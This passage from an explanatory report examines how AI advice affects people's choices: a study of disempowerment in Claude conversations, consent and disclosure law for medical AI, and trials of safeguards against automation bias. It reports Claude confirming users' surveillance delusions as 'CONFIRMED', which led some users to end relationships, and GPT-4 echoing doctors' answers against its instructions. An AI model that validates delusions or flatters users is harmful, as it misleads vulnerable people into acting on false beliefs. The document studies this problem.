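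The standard is harder to apply to personal choices. We can't use a poll to determine whether Frank should become more or less inclined to have surgery, because that depends on his knee, his wife and what he wants. A wider spread of opinion among patients might even be a good sign, if those who most wanted pain relief became surer about surgery and those who dreaded surgery became surer about waiting.

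A hospital could still apply the idea by giving one group of patients several unhurried conversations with a surgeon, a physiotherapist and people who have had the operation, then comparing their choices with those of patients who used an AI adviser. If patients with similar priorities chose similarly in both groups, that would be some evidence that the AI's influence was benign.

### What happens in real conversations

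Experiments can't show how often AI distorts people's choices in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which develops Claude.

The study defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". If Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, that counted as severe potential for distorted beliefs. The potential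 was also severe for value judgements when users systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for actions when they handed over decisions in many parts of life.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development.

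Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a decision may never return to say so, and people with a false belief may never discover it. But regret doesn't prove that a choice went against someone's values. A woman may be sorry she sent a break-up message only because the reply was cruel.

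The ratings are approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, calling a mild case moderate would count as agreement. The results also cover just one company's chatbot over one week.

The percentages don't measure how many choices were involuntary. In most of the conversations that raised concern, people had asked for what they got. Some asked what to text a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Someone who asks for this may have no false belief and be under no pressure. People can freely leave the wording of a message to a chatbot, just as patients can freely leave a decision to their family. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. But some of those who sent Claude's messages later said the words weren't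 really theirs, which suggests they had handed over more than they meant to.

False beliefs are a clearer threat to voluntariness. In some conversations, Claude told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Some users ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Claude's replies undermined these choices even if nobody intended them to, because the users acted on fears that Claude had strengthened without good reason.

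Users' ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which people had acted against their values got a much lower share, presumably because many of those people regretted it. But conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs still got a higher share than average.

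## What must people be told about AI's part in the advice they receive?

Ordinary consent law in Britain and the United States probably doesn't require doctors to mention AI every time it influences their advice. They do have to explain the risks and alternatives that matter to the patient, whether a person or an AI identified them. Newer laws in Italy and Texas require more disclosure, and in the EU people refused credit by an automated system can demand an explanation.

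### What counts as material

The leading British test comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, because she thought most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was injured.

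The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient likely would. Percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because a small risk may threaten something the patient cares about deeply. Doctors also can't meet the duty by "bombarding" patients with technical information.

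The test covers risks and alternatives but doesn't directly cover how a doctor reached her advice. Suppose Frank's surgeon recommends a new knee because software estimates his chance of relief at 80%. She has to explain the expected benefit. If nobody has tested the software on men like him, he would probably also want to know that the figure is unreliable, as he would if it came from an old study of younger patients.

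Suppose the software favours physiotherapy and the surgeon rejects its advice. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a barristers' note on a later Supreme Court case, explains that professional practice determines which alternatives are reasonable, but that a doctor can't mention only the one she prefers. So if physiotherapy is a reasonable option, the surgeon must tell Frank about it. It is less clear whether she must also tell him that the software favoured it. He would learn little from this if she overruled the software because it didn't know about an old injury. If she had no particular reason, he might want to know, much as he would if a second surgeon had disagreed with her.

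If a surgeon had already made up her mind and only glanced at the AI's output, she seems to have nothing to disclose. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* would count AI's influence as material when the doctor uses its output as a reason to choose, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent care is. This test is sensible, but it relies on the surgeon knowing her own reasons, and people are poor judges of what swayed them. Seeing that the output matched her view may have stopped her from reconsidering. A hospital could at least record whether she saw the output before or after making her recommendation.

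### Does silence about AI breach informed consent?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) asks what US law requires doctors to tell patients about AI's part in their advice. In his example, a doctor recommends removing a cancerous prostate and explains the operation carefully, but never mentions that an AI system suggested it. Cohen concludes that in most cases the doctor hasn't broken the law.

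His main reason is that doctors draw on many things they never list, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients. If AI is one more input, courts are unlikely to single it out. He then tries out analogies that might support a duty to disclose:

- Courts have found a breach when a different surgeon from the one the patient agreed to carried out the operation. AI resembles a substitute doctor if the human doctor adopts its recommendations automatically, but not if she weighs them with everything else.
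- Some courts have required doctors to reveal financial interests that could distort their judgement. That comparison works best when a hospital buys AI to save money rather than to improve care.
- A few courts have required doctors to admit inexperience, which might cover a doctor who is only competent to make a diagnosis with the AI's help. Many courts impose no such duty unless the patient asks.

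Cohen argues that doctors don't have to disclose their use of an AI system just because nobody can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin without being able to explain how it worked, and nobody thought this invalidated consent. A patient would certainly want to know that her doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, but Cohen says the problem there is that we have no reason to think the toy works. On this reasoning, a doctor would need to disclose her reliance on AI when there is no good evidence that it is reliable. But Cohen points out that if the aim is to get AI properly tested, regulators could require testing instead.

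He thinks a claim is more plausible when the system is opaque, has an outsized role in the decision or serves to cut costs, and when a patient asks about AI and the doctor misleads her. Even then, he isn't sure it would succeed. His analysis of the precedents is persuasive, but it predates chatbots. The "one more input" comparison has weakened since, because AI can examine a patient's records and recommend an operation, which a journal article can't do. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, suggest an approach based on shared decision-making.

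### Matching disclosure to risk and choice

Bioethicists have since tried to say when doctors should mention AI, whatever the courts require. Mello, Char and Xu published one framework in the medical journal JAMA in 2025. It considers each tool's risk of physical harm, given how likely an error is to reach the patient, and whether the patient could do anything useful with the information, such as opting out or behaving differently. Depending on these two factors, the hospital should ask permission, just tell the patient, or do neither.

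Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* lists what to tell patients about tools that do call for disclosure: that the hospital uses AI, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and any choice the patient has. The second question, whether the patient could do anything, explains why a hospital might ask before recording a consultation but not before running a background alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), which patients usually can't opt out of. But the answer partly depends on the hospital, which could make disclosure seem pointless by offering no alternative.

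Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose three levels of notice and consent. A general written notice, for example on a website, is enough for low-risk systems. Intermediate systems, such as AI scribes that record visits and draft the notes, need the patient's agreement. High-risk systems need a full discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Intermediate systems also need this discussion if refusing them could harm the patient, as when someone with depression turns down a chatbot shown to make therapy more effective.

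They base this on interviews with 20 members of hospital advisory councils, nearly all white and most with degrees, so the proposal is considered but does not establish what patients in general want. Stein and colleagues expect most systems to be low-risk, but they would require full consent for those highly prone to automation bias. If LLMs like the one in Qazi and colleagues' trial count as highly prone, many diagnostic assistants would require full consent.

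Stein and colleagues also argue that doctors needn't tell patients when they overrule AI, because overruling it is the oversight patients expect. This is reasonable when the doctor has spotted a mistake by the AI. But doctors in the kidney trial often kept a wrong diagnosis after GPT-5 had suggested the right one. Patients presumably want oversight because they expect it to improve their care, and some would want to hear about a serious disagreement between their doctor and the AI before an irreversible operation.

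### The case against telling everyone

Doctors could avoid these distinctions by always mentioning AI. Cohen objects that patients might want to know an enormous number of things, and that a long list makes the serious risks harder to notice. One participant in a focus-group study, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. A vague line about "machine learning" would be quick to add but would tell patients almost nothing. Explaining how much confidence the AI's involvement should give them would take much longer.

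A notice can also alarm patients needlessly. If an AI system improves care and patients reject good advice because AI was involved, disclosure harms them. Cohen adds that singling out AI may suggest that it is dangerous.

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) object that hospitals are tempted to use consent to escape responsibility for tools they haven't tested properly, because consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. Patients can't judge whether a sepsis alarm is accurate. A doctor who has good reason to think a tool is faulty shouldn't use it, even if the patient has signed a consent form. A hospital should first show that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then ask which uses are a matter of individual choice.

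This is a strong argument against treating a notice as a substitute for testing, but not against telling patients about tools that have passed. The overload objection is also weaker when AI has changed the recommendation, since a sentence saying so is short and relevant.

### What patients want, and how they react

Most people say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites US surveys in which 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI. When people are asked in more depth, their answers vary. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said a doctor's tools were no more his concern than a plumber's, while another wanted to know whether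 AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

Telling people that a doctor uses AI can lower their opinion of the doctor. In an experiment with 1,276 adults, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, participants rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI, even for administrative work. Average willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 for administrative AI and to about 3.15 for AI that helped with diagnosis or treatment. Those participants were judging a stranger, whereas focus-group participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said that AI wouldn't change their opinion of their own doctor, and some said they would think more highly of a doctor who used it.

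A loss of trust doesn't necessarily make people reject the advice. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults in mid-2024. Each person read six scenarios, such as whether to have a lung biopsy, with advice from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator or a doctor with AI. The researchers compared the first and last of these with the calculator:

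| Compared with a doctor using a calculator | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of trusting the recommendation | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| Odds of being likely to follow it | 0.88 | 0.84 |

For disclosure, the relevant comparison is between a doctor with AI and a doctor alone, which we get by dividing the second column by the first. The odds of trusting a doctor with AI were less than half those of trusting a doctor alone (0.59 / 1.35 = 0.44), but the odds of being likely to follow the advice were almost the same (0.84 / 0.88 = 0.95). These results give little support to the fear that patients will refuse good care when they hear about AI. However, the scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers had told participants that AI can't always explain its predictions, which may have lowered their trust.

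### The fall from 81.6% to 55.3%

Detail about an AI tool can put people off consenting to it. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. When given brief information about an AI tool, 84 (81.6%) consented. When given details about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) did.

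The NYU patients were consenting to the use of an AI scribe, not to treatment or to a doctor taking AI's advice. Koliou and colleagues point out that "consent for medical AI" can refer to the treatment itself, to AI's part in the recommendation or to the use of personal data. The NYU result mostly concerns data use. Privacy was a major worry for these patients, and 59.2% didn't want their data to go to the company that made the tool.

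The figures also seem to be answers to survey scenarios in which the same people considered both versions, not decisions made in a clinic. The longer version added several facts at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. Lawrence and colleagues cite a very different result from the health system Kaiser Permanente, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused an AI scribe after standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. Real patients may be less worried, or they may not read signs and may find it hard to refuse a doctor in person.

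If people withdraw their agreement when they learn where a recording goes, that information was material to them and their earlier agreement wasn't well informed, so the drop of 26 percentage points isn't simply a drawback of disclosure. Some may have overestimated the danger, but the remedy is a clearer explanation. One doctor in the study said that "asking in itself causes suspicion", which is a reason to inform patients before the visit, when they have time to think.

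People would probably be even more wary of AI that gives advice. In the same survey, 63.1% were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, 42.7% with AI supporting treatment plans, and 30.1% with AI supporting diagnosis.

### Consent forms for trials of AI

Researchers have a stricter duty to explain themselves than doctors giving ordinary care, yet many say little about AI. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, examined the forms for 114 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry:

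- 58% didn't disclose the type of AI or its use, whereas only 30% of the registry entries left out the AI method. Some researchers had therefore told the registry more than they told the participants.
- 18% mentioned no risks at all, and another 37% said there were no additional risks.
- 45% didn't explain what would happen to the data of people who withdrew. Only four forms gave participants a choice.
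- 14% were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written below the researchers' limit for difficulty. Forms for riskier trials were no easier to read.

Some of these omissions are less serious than others. In some trials AI only processed data and didn't affect anyone's care. The registered forms may also differ from the ones participants signed, and staff may have explained more in person.

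Su and colleagues propose a 17-item checklist. Forms would state the type of AI, its role and how independently it acts, and describe any departure from standard care. They would present risks as prominently as benefits and identify what is unknown. They would also explain how data are stored and let participants choose what happens to their data if they withdraw. Participants would get a visual aid tested for comprehension, updates if the AI changes and several ways to ask questions.

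Most of the checklist is sensible. The item on independence may be the most useful, because people learn from it whether software or a doctor will decide what happens to them. Knowing that a system uses "deep learning" helps them much less. The readability limit is lenient. It allows text at the lowest college level, or about tenth grade for high-risk trials, while US guidance recommends sixth grade. Four experts reviewed the checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether participants understand more with it.

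### Laws on notice and explanation

Several laws require a notice or an explanation without asking whether AI's role was material in the *Montgomery* sense.

| Law | In force since | What people must be told |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | The logic and likely consequences of significant decisions made solely by automated means |
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | That generative AI produced a message about their health, and how to reach a human |
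| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | That their practitioner uses AI for diagnosis |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | 10 October 2025 | That AI is used in their care |
| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | That AI is used in a health service or treatment, normally by the day it begins |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* confirms the 2026 date for the AI Act's rule on direct interaction and describes the Italian duty as covering any use of AI in a patient's care. California's narrower law requires no notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a patient may never know that AI wrote a reply their doctor skimmed and approved. The exemption relies on the doctor to catch errors, but the evidence on automation bias gives some reason to doubt that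 they will.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions usually don't apply to a doctor who weighs an AI recommendation and decides for herself, but they can apply to a score that someone else acts on. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of 27 February 2025, the court explained what such people must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company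 claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of AI's role in certain significant decisions, even if a person made the final choice. This right covers listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage, but most diagnostic software is not on the list. People subject to the listed uses must also be told that AI is being used. Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of the rules for the listed uses by up to 16 months, so the date may have changed.

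A notice may satisfy the law and still be of little use to the person who gets it. If Frank lived in Texas, he would learn that his surgeon had used AI, but not whether it had changed her advice. She could tell him in under a minute that a program trained on earlier patients estimates his chance of relief at 80%, that she would have said 60%, and that the program has no record that he looks after his wife.

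## Which safeguards help people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice?

A safeguard that makes doctors suspicious of every AI recommendation leads them to reject more bad advice but also more good advice, and one that makes AI more convincing has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error, a safeguard has to show people which recommendations to doubt. Evidence that people can check quickly and warnings about particular cases seem most likely to do this. Clarifying questions make people accept more AI advice, both good and bad.

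### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can expose a mistake in an AI's advice. If software advises against an operation because of the patient's heart failure, but the patient has a healthy heart, the surgeon knows to ignore the advice. But a wrong recommendation can also come with a convincing explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

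Checking an explanation also takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. It is easy to see that a route drawn on a map runs into a river, but a doctor who reads why a shadow on a scan is harmless may have to study the whole scan again to check the explanation.

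*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make an LLM's advice easier to check. The study gave 208 people eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An LLM had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. It was right about half of them. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use its verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the LLM had relied on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the LLM's certainty or doubt.

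In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. Some radiologists worked without AI advice, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a plain answer, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
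|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Verdict and certainty | 73% | 36% |
| Fact-checking | The same, with reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Fact-checking | The same, with reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |
| Radiology | Plain answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Radiology | List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Radiology | Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges for radiology depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. For the list, the figures refer to its first diagnosis.

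In the fact-checking experiment, people followed correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice, with or without explanations. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Warren and colleagues think explanations didn't cause over-reliance because people had access to the evidence. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies clicked on links to sources only 10 to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably made people more likely to open them.

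However, every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much difference access to them made. Explanations also partly replaced checking, since 83% of the documents-only group opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that saw explanations. And rejecting a verdict had no downside for participants, because they could always choose more research, whereas a doctor with a sick patient often has to decide without waiting for more.

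Among the radiologists, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the plain answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5) could be due to chance. But GPT-4 was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80% of cases) than with the plain answer (75%) or the first diagnosis on the list (65%). Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain answer, so their advantage seems to come in large part from getting better advice and accepting more of it. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the format made no difference to whether GPT-4 was right, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although it remained significant in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. The reasoning also took longer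 to read, at about 189 words instead of 63.

The list did worst, perhaps because five diagnoses look complete and doctors stop searching for a sixth. Some of its mistakes may also have been easier to accept because they were close to the right answer. For a woman whose eye tumour had spread, the list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma, the correct diagnosis. The figures also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without GPT-4.

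### Showing the advice before or after

Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's advice can compare it with their own view, which should make them less likely to adopt its mistakes. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared answering before and after seeing the AI's analysis. Seventy US doctors had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group saw GPT-4's analysis first. The other answered with ordinary resources such as Google, pasted their answers into the chat, read GPT-4's analysis and then kept or revised their answers. GPT-4 could also set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

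Doctors who used GPT-4 first averaged 85%, while those who answered on their own first averaged 82% after using it, up from 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. Doctors who used GPT-4 first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the most practical parts of the score, the final diagnosis and the next steps. They were also about a minute faster per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

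Answering first took more time and had no measurable benefit. But GPT-4 averaged 87% on these cases by itself, so doctors had good reason to follow it. Answering first might have helped if the researchers had planted errors, but they didn't.

When GPT-4's advice came second, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. All but one of the falls were by one point out of four. Some of the rises may have come from taking a second look.

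The order affected GPT-4 as well. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. It sometimes drew on the doctor's answer despite instructions to ignore it. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would have been relying partly on their own answer repeated back to them. There seems to be a simple remedy, which is for the software to analyse the case before it gets the doctor's answer and keep the result hidden until the doctor has committed to one.

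For people without expertise, reading the original material first can considerably weaken an AI's influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 Americans rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash. After the product description, participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order. The researchers had edited each summary into a positive and a negative version. A summary shown first moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points towards it on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

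The experiment can't show which reading order led to better judgements, because the researchers assigned the positive and negative versions without regard to the product's quality. If Frank reads the hospital's leaflet before an AI summary of it, the summary will probably influence him less, even if it is excellent. If he reads the summary first, the leaflet could still correct a bad summary, provided he goes on to read it. He might not know which had influenced him. In about 28% of cases, participants rated the reviews as more helpful when the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

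### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are devices that interrupt hasty decisions, such as the checklists and pauses long used in medicine and aviation. An AI system may require people to commit to an answer before seeing its advice, show them only part of the advice, or prompt them to say why it might be wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did.

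*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. That is discouraging, because a hospital would want a safeguard to work for tired and impatient doctors too.

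Later tests had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. Again, people who were less fond of demanding thinking benefited least. Thinking harder may not help when nothing in the file shows whether a patient will become violent.

Withholding part of an explanation worked better on tasks where people could check the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none, and partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But according to *AI Watchdog*, research on partial solutions found that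 showing the complete solution worked even better. If so, people benefited from having something to check rather than from having part of it left out.

Requiring an initial answer can also backfire if people don't take it seriously. That may be why doctors in the kidney trial who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions gave worse initial answers than doctors who got no AI. The slower order in Everett and colleagues' trial also added a minute and a half per case, which would come to about 38 minutes in a day with 25 patients. Hospitals would probably do better to require an initial answer only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

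### Warnings about particular cases

Telling a doctor that an AI is right 90% of the time may correct her overall trust in it, but it won't help her identify which recommendations are wrong. A warning about a particular recommendation might help her do that. Qazi and colleagues found in an earlier trial that even doctors trained to use AI did worse with flawed recommendations. They then tested both safeguards together.

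*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 doctors with AI training received six written cases, along with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations they could consult if they wished. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations each doctor received, but only the treatment group got warnings. These doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, then a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

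According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings to set the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models give ratings of 95%, 80% and 70%, the average is about 82% and the doctor sees a red light.

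Doctors who were given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who weren't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed recommendations had lowered scores by 14 points, though that trial involved different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT.

This is promising, because a coloured light takes almost no time to read and directs attention to the cases that need it. But the overall score combines sound and flawed recommendations. If the warnings didn't change scores on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If they made doctors reject some good advice and lowered scores on the sound cases by 5 points, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 20. Both possibilities fit the result, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected under-reliance.

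The lights may also work less well on mistakes the AI makes itself. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sensible answer, but they may miss one of ChatGPT's own because LLMs can share misconceptions, and one of the three raters was the model that gave the advice. A doctor could then see a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis. That matters because people in the fact-checking experiment used 63% of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47% of those given with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the LLM was right.

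The light turns green only when all three models are completely confident, so many sound recommendations will presumably get an orange light, and doctors may learn to ignore it. The trial also can't show whether the lights or the accuracy reminder produced most of the effect.

### Clarifying questions

A chatbot that asks questions can get facts people didn't think to mention, which should improve its advice. But answering questions also changes how carefully people read the reply.

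In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each decision had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. For half of the participants, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Each person got three replies, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one.

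| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty replies by similar amounts. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people got hardly any better at telling correct replies from faulty ones. With the questions, people felt better understood and more satisfied, but their general trust in the AI didn't change.

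Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because replies that followed people's preferences suited them better. People who were asked no questions sometimes requested changes because they wanted something else. Reduced under-reliance therefore doesn't explain all of the higher acceptance of correct replies.

People were more likely to miss a mistake on a topic the AI had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty replies that broke a requirement on such a topic, compared with 43% when the requirement concerned another topic. For example, someone who told the AI they wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected this but delivered the lock in two weeks, when they needed it within one. Similarly, if a chatbot asks Frank whether anyone depends on him and he mentions his wife, he may be less likely to question its advice about how soon he can lift her.

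Chatbots should still ask such questions, because an answer that ignores his wife would be worse. But the reply could list the requirements it was written to meet and point out what he should confirm with his surgeon. Sources alone may not be enough to help people spot errors. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one reply that broke a requirement and another with a false claim that contradicted a source. Six people noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the false claim.

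### An AI that declines to answer

An AI can also prevent over-reliance by giving no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on all eight, but showed the other group "No advice available" for two of the middle four. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

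The effect of an AI sometimes declining to give advice depended on how skilled people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes declined, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, 68.1% accepted it if the AI had sometimes declined and 73.4% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. People's accuracy before the advice didn't predict how they reacted.

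Constant advice seems to have tired the self-rated experts. When their first answers were wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes declined to advise went from 61% to 67%. The second group also reported about 20% less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower effort explains why this group stayed receptive, but in their own analysis it accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point average difference in acceptance between the groups.

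The AI declined to give advice at random, so its refusals didn't indicate which decisions were difficult. All the advice it gave was sound. The experiment therefore shows that declining can reduce under-reliance among people who think they are experts, but it can't show how many bad decisions refusals would prevent in practice, which depends on how well the AI can identify when its advice is likely to be wrong.

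Current models differ widely in how often they guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of such questions. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

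These percentages measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. That is about 18 wrong answers and 12 declined questions. Another model answers only 50 correctly but gives wrong answers to just 4% of the rest, which is two wrong answers and 48 declined questions. The second model is safer for someone who can't check the answers, though the first may be more useful to someone who can. A patient should probably prefer the second if she can ask a doctor whenever it declines. If she has nobody else to ask, she may switch to a chatbot that always answers.

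### What the law asks of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

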